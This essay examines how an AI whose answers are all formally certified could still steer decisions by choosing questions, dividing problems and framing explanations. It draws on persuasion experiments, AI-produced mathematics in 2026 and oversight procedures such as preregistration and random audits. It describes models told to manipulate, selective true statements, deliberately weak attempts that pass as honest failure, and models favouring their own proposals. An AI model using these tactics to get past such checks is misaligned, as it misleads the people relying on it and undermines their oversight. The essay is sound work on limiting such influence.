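A certificate would have stopped this trick. The seller asked a yes-or-no question, and proof that the buyer has built only housing does not show that the buyer will build housing again. A seller who had decided in advance which statement had to be proved, and accepted nothing else, would have seen that the question was still unanswered. The sceptical reader in Milgrom's theory would also have assumed the worst. Paltering works when the speaker chooses which true statement to offer, as an AI does when it reports on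 its own results.

### Facts as the means of persuasion

Political persuasion gives an AI much more room to choose its facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade each person of a given position, using one of eight strategies.

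The most successful strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

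Hackenburg and colleagues then used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is encouraging, because a check for truth would have rejected some of what the most persuasive models said.

The experiments did not test how persuasive the models would be with only accurate claims. As a rough guide, suppose a checker removed 5 of the 25 claims in a conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the effect would fall by 1.5 points, from about 10 points to about 8.5. The 0.30 figure comes from a correlation across strategies, so the true loss could be larger or smaller. The model could also replace the rejected claims with accurate ones that favour the same side.

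### Two facts out of four

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the persuader wins by choosing which facts to reveal. A target must pick one of three policy proposals and already knows five of nine facts about them. The researchers designed each game so that the target starts out favouring C, would favour B with all the facts, and will favour A, the persuader's choice, after learning two particular facts.

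In a simplified example, a proposal gains a point for each known effect the target likes and loses one for each the target dislikes. Suppose the four missing facts are one good effect of A, two good effects of B and one bad effect of C.

| Proposal | Score at the start | After the facts about A and C | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

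Certifying the two revealed facts would not help this target, because the target gives B no credit for effects nobody has mentioned. If the baseline is a target who hears everything, the persuader's residual influence on the choice of A is 1.

OpenAI's model o3 did very well at persuading a computer program that reasoned in this way when o3 could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to ask for this information, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both versions. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it could see the target's knowledge and values or related survey answers. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relied on rhetoric more than on planning. Much more capable models now exist, and they may not share o3's trouble with asking the right questions.

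### An AI told not to deceive

Google DeepMind came closest to testing a model restricted to the truth. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. Its instructions for half of these people were to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, and for the other half not to invent misinformation or deceive.

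| Topic | AI told not to deceive, compared with one-sided cards | AI told to manipulate, compared with AI told not to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed or strengthened their views, or agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Investment | More people changed or strengthened their views, or put money in | More people strengthened their views; otherwise no significant difference |
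| Supplements | Fewer people strengthened their views | More people switched sides |

On policy, the ban on deception did not measurably reduce the model's influence. On supplements, the model under the ban did no better than the cards at changing people's minds and worse at reinforcing the views they already had. Since the cards also gave only one side, the comparison shows what conversation adds to a selection of facts, but not the effect of the selection itself.

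An instruction also restricts a model less than a checker does. The restricted model still used at least one manipulative tactic in 8.8% of its policy messages, compared with 30.3% for the model told to manipulate. Many of these tactics, such as appeals to guilt, can be used without a false statement, and would then pass a truth check.

### Trust earned by correct answers

Checking helps people discount an AI that is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the AI that was right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was wrong 48% of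 the time.

Feedback can also make later steering easier. In the first experiment, some participants saw the AI give correct advice four times in a row before it argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. It still persuaded them far more often than chance would explain, although there were only 24 of them. An AI whose proofs always pass the checker would build a similar record, and readers might extend their trust from the proofs to its unchecked explanations.

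### Trials in which persuasion changed nothing

Other experiments found no effect. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied people who were looking for information themselves. In the first trial, 1,147 British adults used either a chatbot or a search engine to research political topics such as immigration and climate change. They rated how much they agreed with true and false statements before and after.

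Doing research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and the chatbots were as effective as web search and slightly faster. Research also moved people's own political views somewhat towards the progressive side, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The chatbots therefore had no detectable influence beyond that of web search.

In the second trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o with ordinary instructions, instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side, or instructions to support whatever the user already believed. The special instructions changed the gain in accurate beliefs by 0.03 on the statistical model's scale, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.12. Research itself had produced a gain of 0.26 in the first trial. Telling GPT-4o to persuade or agree with people therefore did not leave them noticeably worse informed.

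One reason may be that the participants had a question of their own to research, so they decided much of what was discussed. In the political persuasion experiments, the AI started with a position and argued for it. If this explains the difference, people who choose their own questions have some protection even when the AI answering them has an aim.

The result does not rule out steering. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range extends beyond both limits. An effect almost half as large as that of research would still fit the data. The chatbot's side was also chosen at random, and the statistical model did not account for which side it argued. If the chatbot talked one person into a false claim and another out of it, the two changes could cancel. The trial tested whether persuasive chatbots make people less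 accurate on average, not whether they move people toward the side they argue for.

### One page of results, two summaries

The cleanest test of explaining results kept the underlying information the same for everyone. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses in advance. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, drawn entirely from the page, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

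On a six-point scale, the summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than the page alone did, and the summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Two people who saw the same twelve results could therefore end up almost 0.8 points apart. People spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary.

The effects on people's stated intentions were weaker. The summary of harms lowered intentions by 0.35 points and changed support for regulation by about the same amount, but the summary of benefits had no significant effect on either. Putting a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle changed attitudes only slightly and had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. Participants answered right after reading and could not click on the results, so the lasting effect on someone who cares about the question may be smaller.

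A checker that tested only faithfulness, meaning whether the page supported each sentence in the summary, would have passed both versions. Unlike a formal proof, this check would not show that the claims were true, because some of the pages contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterwards.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

The experiments gave an AI a side to argue for, but in most conversations it has none. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations without an assigned side, using software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values.

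Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and lower in technical ones, which are closer to the work that certificates cover. This is good evidence that today's assistants seldom exert gross influence by accident, although even a low rate would affect many people among a billion users.

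Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not determine why. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so complaints would not reveal the problem. Some conversations contained signs of actual harm, such as people regretting that they had sent messages the AI wrote for them.

Ratings like these work better for influence that is visible in the conversation, such as an assistant confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, than for omissions. The software would probably rate a correct, polite answer about the spar's static strength as harmless. The low rates are therefore better evidence about blatant distortion than about the selective truth that a certificate would let through.

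### Posing, dividing and explaining in these studies

| Study | Check on truth | Influence it comes closest to measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Allen, Watts and Rand | Fact-checkers flagged some links | Explaining, through what headlines imply, and posing, through which stories people see |
| Rogers and colleagues | The script contained only true sentences | Explaining, including the choice to answer a different question |
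| Hackenburg and colleagues | Fact-checking afterwards, with nothing blocked | Posing and explaining together |
| Moore and colleagues | No separate check | Posing, as the choice of which facts to reveal |
| Akbulut and colleagues | An instruction not to deceive | Explaining in conversation |
| Jones and colleagues | Correct answers revealed afterwards | Trust in explanations |
| Luettgau and colleagues | None on the chatbot | Explaining, when users choose the questions |
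| Xu and colleagues | The summary used only what was on the page | Explaining |
| Sharma and colleagues | None | All three, but only as potential |

None of these studies isolated the effect of how a problem is divided. The fault-tree experiments did, but they involved no AI and no check for truth. The experiments on sponsored books and on AI summaries of product reviews measured the effects of order and wording, also without a check for truth.

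No study has measured how much an AI can steer decisions by choosing questions, dividing problems or explaining results when all its answers are certified, although one could. Participants would decide whether to approve spars whose true condition the researchers know, and an AI would have 200 certified facts about each spar. Half the participants would see the five facts the AI chose to win approval, and half would see five from a standard checklist. The difference between their approval rates would measure the influence the AI still has by choosing questions. To measure explaining, the researchers would keep the five facts fixed and change only the AI's account of them. To measure dividing, they would keep the facts and the wording fixed and change only how "fit for service" is divided into parts.

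## Who chooses the questions in AI-assisted research

Nobody has run that experiment, but mathematicians were in a similar situation in the second half of 2026. AI companies sent them hundreds of theorems, many with a certificate, and the public record shows fairly clearly who chose the questions and who wrote the explanations.

| Result (2026) | Who posed the question | Who divided the problem | Who explained the result | What the checker covered |
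|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Claude, with a mathematician at Anthropic | Mathematicians and several AIs, after the release | The theorem |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | Mathematicians, who made it a prize problem in 2000 | OpenAI's agents | A paper from OpenAI | The theorem, but not the paper's argument |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force, November | Mathematicians, as above | Two mathematicians, with heavy use of AI | A draft paper from the same team | The theorem |
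| 372 open problems, October | Mathematicians, but OpenAI chose which problems to try | OpenAI's model, usually from one prompt | AI-written papers | The theorem, in 42% of cases |

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its non-trivial zeros lie on one line. People had also written a formal version of this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, before there was a proof to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports it as part of the Lean library Mathlib. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community then put Mathlib's statement in its own file, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines prove exactly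 that statement.

The AI had no say in the question, so it had no influence through that choice. The way it divided the problem could not mislead anyone about the answer either, because the kernel checked the final theorem along with all the parts. This is the closest real case to the machine in the provability-oracle dialogue that proves only theorems people have picked. The main difference is that Alpöge did not seal the AI in a box. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude for months, but the certificate does not depend on anything they said to each other.

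The only step left was to explain the result. At first Alpöge published little explanation, just a four-page note and the code. He said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take over two years to read at 300 pages a day.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the next day and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The certificate does not cover the guide, which deals only with the zeta function and reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses in classical language without proving any of them outright.

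On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Six kernels accepted the compact edition. So the AI that found the proof also helped to write two of the accounts people will learn it from. Claude's part in writing them can't change whether anyone should believe the hypothesis, but it may affect which ideas mathematicians see as central, and so what they work on next. There is no sign that Claude slanted either account, and Rubinstein's use of AIs from three companies gives some protection against that.

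A readable proof without a certificate did worse. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

### What counts as solving Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The famous question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that OpenAI announced a solution to this Millennium Prize problem on 8 September. OpenAI's theorem is that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that it can happen with no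 outside force.

Both theorems have Lean proofs, but whether the September one solves the problem depends on the problem's wording. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements, and the two that assert blow-up allow a smooth outside force. By that wording, OpenAI had solved it in September. Someone who wanted to know what a fluid does when left alone could reasonably say that the problem stayed open until November. The November theorem is stronger, because zero counts as a smooth force. Lean can be used to check that it implies the September theorem, but not to settle which of the two should be called the solution.

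Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the problem was not important for its direct physical applications, and that neither answer would radically change how people model weather or climate. A newspaper reader might also take "solved" to mean better weather forecasts. Tao valued the problem as a source of new techniques, and he worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could "contaminate" it as a source of further advances. A yes-or-no answer with a certificate doesn't supply those techniques.

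After the November releases, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from most to least "digested". The proof of blow-up for the related Euler equations ranked first because it was human-readable. The Navier–Stokes proof was second, with a clear strategy but a paper that still needed professional writing. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean. All three had Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects only how well each had been explained. Tao also noted that the Navier–Stokes proof followed one of the routes people had expected to work, computing an approximate solution and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. Humans had therefore already worked out the main division of the problem.

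### A paper that the certificate does not cover

OpenAI released its September theorem with a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the two do not match. They begin with a school-level example, that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², even though at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and that product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only the wrong argument and was told that Lean had accepted "the proof" would have trusted that argument.

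In OpenAI's paper, one estimate controls the smoothness of a quantity by using four extra derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. A pressure estimate in the paper also differs from its Lean counterpart in both content and proof. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they do not say it is wrong. The theorem holds even if the paper's proof is wrong, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn how blow-up works is relying on an explanation that the Lean kernel never checked.

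They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they rank as harder than the halting problem, which is itself unsolvable. But this result concerns the worst case, and in practice ChatGPT took under three and a half minutes to point out the mismatch between four derivatives and five once they told it which lemma worried them. Comparing an explanation with its certificate may therefore take little time when someone thinks to ask for it.

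### Hundreds of answers at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), so the model made nearly all the decisions about how to divide each problem.

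Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of all the problems it had tried) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some results also depended on others in the same release. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relied on two other new results that were still unconfirmed.

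OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the number of attempts, which Willison (2026) noted was missing from its August release of ten solved problems. But humans seem to be doing a smaller share of the explaining than they did in August. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that humans prepared the August manuscripts with the model (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The October release was too large for that kind of attention, and OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

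Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which were already known, and that OpenAI's papers fail to do this. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and exposition, and says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. That should help, but the company producing the results will also be paying for much of the work of interpreting them.

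### Whose agenda the answers follow

An AI that answers only what it can solve might shift mathematics toward problems that suit it. One way to check is to compare the solved problems with those mathematicians already cared about. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

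The kinds of answer look ordinary too, with no apparent excess of counterexamples, which might suit an AI because a search can find them and a checker can confirm them easily. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October problems, also about a fifth.

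The figures also allow a rough test of whether the model avoids the questions people care about. The October results include 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important. OpenAI can't have tried more than 500 of these, so the model succeeded on at least 18% of those it tried. The other 282 successes came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most about 8%. The model therefore succeeded at least twice as often on the listed problems as on the rest. OpenAI may have spent more computing on them, as it apparently did for one result about the zeta function, but the figures give no sign of avoidance.

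Famous problems may suit AI because people have spent decades developing ideas around them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two October problems that he thought could hardly be more different.

How people write down a problem also matters. Many of AI's successes up to the summer of 2026 were on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom had collected on a website, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom, rather than an AI, helped pose the question by working out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

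All these counts can show that AI answers human questions, but not whether it also steers people toward its own. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) measures progress by problems solved from existing lists, such as Hilbert's and the Millennium problems, and calls the measure crude. A new question from an AI would not appear on any such list. The list of 500 is different because, as Leech and colleagues point out, AIs ranked its problems by importance, though the problems themselves came from humans.

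The answers an AI produces also influence which questions researchers choose next. One October result ruled out "Siegel zeros", a hypothetical kind of exception that had troubled number theorists for decades, and four other papers in the release cite it. Two weeks later, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed a project, inspired by the activity around these zeros, that would use AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it. Tao chose the project himself, but he might well have chosen another if the model had solved a different tenth of the problems on OpenAI's list.

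### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work"

A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In reply, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all his strange new identities. This is a convincing defence of unrequested theorems. In one sense mathematicians had also asked, since they had published most of these problems as open. But they had not decided that a company should answer them in bulk in one week, without the explanations that normally come with a proof. Tao's worry about Navier–Stokes was similar, since when and how a problem is answered can affect what people get from the answer.

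In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that deciding which questions are worth asking is now a central part of a mathematician's job. When proofs were hard, mathematicians could judge a result by the difficulty of the barrier it broke. Now they have to say openly what they value. Braverman is happy for AI to help explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to us", because the community's own judgement is the standard.

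This is a good answer to the claim that AI will soon outperform people at choosing questions, which assumes that the choice has a correct answer. It is a weaker answer to the worry about steering. A mathematician can have the final say, as the spar manager did, and still choose from a list that an AI ranked, after reading summaries that an AI wrote.

### Questions that came from an AI

Clear cases of AI-chosen questions are still rare. In one, Anthropic staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This attempt, which came before the successful one, failed, but Claude proved something else along the way, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". Claude volunteered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of the company's mathematicians then worked out what was new, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean proof. Lean could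 check the theorem, but not whether it was worth two mathematicians' time. Claude's suggestion to involve a number theorist left that judgement to humans.

An older case shows more clearly how a machine can suggest a direction. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from several others that describe its geometry. The network predicted it well, and an analysis showed that its predictions depended mostly on three of the inputs. Mathematicians used this to form a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, and then proved a corrected version. The analysis led them to a connection they might otherwise have missed, but they wrote the question themselves.

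### Narrower topics in other sciences

There is much more data on research outside mathematics, but its results have no certificates. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers that had used AI methods, and checked its labels against those of experts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured by how widely they spread out on a map that places similar papers close together. Engagement between scientists, measured by how much papers that build on the same work cite one another, was also 22% lower in research that used AI.

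Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists toward the areas with the most data. If so, a tool can narrow the range of questions scientists study without proposing any, because people choose questions it can help with. OpenAI's October results may have a similar effect, since mathematicians may now turn to problems that the new theorems make easier.

The study is correlational, however. Fields with plenty of data may attract AI and also have a narrower range of topics for other reasons, and scientists who adopt AI early may differ from their colleagues in ways the comparison doesn't account for. Most of the AI in the data is much older than today's agents, and scientists mainly used it to analyse data for questions they had chosen. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an AI proposes the questions. A 4.63% reduction in spread is modest, and does not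 mean that scientists abandoned one topic in twenty.

### How good the models' research judgement is

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested judgement more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A model's score on questions with known answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it chooses questions or explains results.

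One organisation's tasks and graders are a narrow sample, and Sauer's experience shows that reusing an old idea can be what a problem needs. But trouble picking out the key finding is a weakness in explaining results, and a model with it could prove two hundred true things about a spar and put the wrong one at the top of its report, even if it had no aim of its own.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. If an institute asked such a model to rank research proposals, including some of the model's own, the institute's agenda could tilt toward the model's ideas.

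## Procedures that limit the influence

If an institute's AI favours its own proposals, the institute could write its list of questions before consulting the AI. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have suggested several procedures of this kind. Each limits the AI's influence over which questions are asked, how problems are divided or how results are explained, but each also has drawbacks. No published trial has tested any of them on an AI whose answers all come with certificates, so the evidence comes from medicine, laboratory games and theory.

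### Fixing the questions and the rule first

People can write down the questions, and a rule that turns the answers into a decision, before anyone sees an answer. For a wing spar, the rule might be "approve it if the AI proves static strength, fatigue life and corrosion resistance, and otherwise reject it". The AI then doesn't choose the questions or divide the problem. Its explanations also matter less, because the manager follows the rule instead of interpreting the proofs.

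Scientists call this preregistration. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published by 2000, 17 found a benefit. Researchers then had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of the next 25 trials found a benefit. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers whose plans a journal had accepted before the results existed. Because neither comparison is an experiment, the gaps may have other causes. Treatments for heart disease had improved by 2000, which left new drugs less room to help, and psychologists may save their riskier ideas for journals that accept plans. But the gaps are large, which suggests that the freedom to choose a question after seeing the data had produced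 many favourable answers.

A plan helps only if somebody compares it with the report. Ben Goldacre's team (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had departed from their registered outcomes. Certificates make the comparison easier because software does it.

The main drawback is that people must already know what to ask. A fixed list also excludes good suggestions from the AI, and a rigid rule may reject a sound spar because one proof is hard to find. If the AI drafts the list or the rule, the procedure fails to limit its influence, because the AI has then shaped the decision before giving any answers, and checking those answers won't reveal it.

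### Listing every question tried

A team that wants the AI's suggestions can require it to list every question it considered or tried, including the failures. This limits how much the AI can steer decisions by choosing questions and, if the list includes sub-questions, by dividing problems. It also helps with the difficulty in Dye's model, where investors can't tell whether a manager has bad news or no news. A spar manager who reads "fatigue: 40 hours of computing, no proof" has more reason to be suspicious than one who reads nothing about fatigue.

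The list should come from the software around the AI, which can record every statement the AI tries to prove and the computing time it spends. No log can include questions the AI considered but never wrote down. The log also doesn't show how hard the AI tried, because a deliberately poor attempt looks much like an honest failure.

Few people would read a long list in full. OpenAI's October release solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, so a list of the rest would have about 3,600 entries. Readers may also infer too little from what they see, as many did in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game. The list is more useful with a rule for acting on it, for example that any question on the team's checklist without a proof counts against approval. Unravelling, in which readers take silence as bad news, then no longer depends on how sceptical each reader is.

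### Drawing questions at random

Suppose 4 of the 40 questions about a design would expose a flaw, and a team has time for 10. An AI that picks the 10 can avoid all 4. If the team draws them at random, the chance of missing all 4 is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30,

so the team finds a flaw 70% of the time. The draw removes the AI's choice among the questions but not its influence over the list. If the AI adds 60 harmless questions, the team's chance of finding a flaw falls to 35%. People can respond by sorting the questions into topics and drawing some from each, and whoever defines the topics then has some of the influence that comes from dividing.

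Random draws also waste effort on unimportant questions and, in this example, miss important ones 30% of the time. A sensible procedure always includes the questions that everyone knows are essential and draws the rest at random.

Drawing at random can also test an AI's recommendations. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suggest that an institute choosing research projects fund both the AI's recommendation and a project drawn at random from the same list, then judge later which did better. An AI that chose no better than chance would win at least 9 rounds out of 10 only about 1% of the time. This test would detect an AI that chooses badly, but not one that chooses good projects that also serve its own aim.

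### Several AIs that propose questions

Another option is to let several AIs propose questions. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, extend the prosecutor's problem to several persuaders who each openly choose an investigation. They prove that adding persuaders, or setting their aims further apart, never makes the set of stable outcomes less informative, because a persuader can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away.

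In the prosecutor example, the judge convicts 60 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. A defence lawyer could order a test that identifies exactly one of the guilty with certainty. That leaves 29 guilty and 30 innocent people, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears two of the innocent, which leaves 29 guilty and 28 innocent, and the judge convicts those 57. One side or the other always gains from another test until the judge knows everything, so full information is the only stable outcome.

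This requires a decision that changes abruptly at some probability, as the judge's does. If a manager instead allows flights in proportion to the probability that a spar is fit, neither side gains from another question, and opposed advisers may reveal nothing.

It also requires opposed aims. With two prosecutors, stopping at 60 convictions is stable, because neither wants the judge to learn more. Full disclosure is also stable, because neither can undo what the other reveals, but both prefer stopping at 60. Ten AIs with one shared aim may therefore be no better than one. Telling an AI to argue for rejection isn't enough, because people who can't verify its aims can't verify that it opposes the other AI. Models from different companies may also resemble one another without any agreement between them.

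Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested the theory with people. A receiver had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from three red and seven blue ones. A persuader who earned money when the receiver guessed red could choose an accurate detector, a slanted one or none. In some groups, an opponent who earned money when the receiver guessed blue then chose a detector too. Receivers with two opposed persuaders got more information and earned more than those with one, but they were far from fully informed. Most of the gain came from the opponent's detector. The first persuader still chose the slanted detector most often, and earned as much with it as with the accurate one because opponents and receivers made mistakes.

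Companies that each promote their own AI's proposal compete with one another, but their interests are not directly opposed. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that such rivals disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit as that number approaches infinity.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the receiver can take in any amount of information without effort, so no adviser can crowd out another's question with trivial ones. That assumption fails for a team with time for only five questions. Wu and Ye cite an experiment in which several committees did not give a legislature significantly more information than one did, apparently because the extra information confused the legislators.

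Competition between AIs limits the influence they gain by choosing questions, and by dividing problems if they propose rival divisions. It works poorly against the influence they gain by explaining results, because competing explanations tend to cancel out the effect of the evidence.

### Explaining the bare statement

A better safeguard for explanations is a second person who has not seen the AI's account. This person receives only the formal statement, its definitions and the decision people have to make, and writes down what a proof would and would not establish. The decision-maker should read this before the AI's version, because a listener may adopt the first account they hear as a new starting point.

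Having someone other than the AI explain a result from its formal statement takes time from a person who can read such statements, although they are short. It also can't correct a poor choice of question, since an explainer who sees only a statement about static strength may never think of fatigue. Using another AI as the explainer saves that person's time, but the two AIs may make the same mistakes, such as leaving out a theorem's conditions.

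No trial has tested this procedure on certificates. Xu and colleagues' search experiment supports it indirectly, because a second summary of the page would have shown readers that the one-sided summary left something out.

### Data for a biased interpreter

Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, asks what an honest researcher should publish when they can't stop a biased party from interpreting the results. In Jain's example, a voter thinks a policy is 40% likely to be good and supports it if that probability rises to 50%. A politician always wants support and may propose any interpretation of the results. As in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the voter adopts whichever interpretation makes the results more likely.

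Suppose the researcher's study reveals whether the policy is good. An unfavourable result then has a probability of 60%. When it occurs, the politician claims that good policies always produce this result and bad ones produce it two thirds of the time. That would make the result's probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80%, so the voter prefers the politician's account. The probability that the policy is good becomes 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%, and the voter supports the policy. When the result is favourable, the politician agrees with the researcher.

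The researcher does better with a weaker study, which gives the unfavourable result for every bad policy and for half of the good ones. That result has a probability of 80% under the true account, and the politician can't offer another account that fits it better and would win support.

| What the researcher publishes | Policies supported per 100 | Correct votes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 |
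| The whole truth, with no politician | 40 | 100 |
| The whole truth, with the politician | 100 | 40 |
| The weaker study, with the politician | 20 | 80 |

Publishing everything can therefore be worse than publishing nothing, which is a warning about full question lists when the AI also explains the results.

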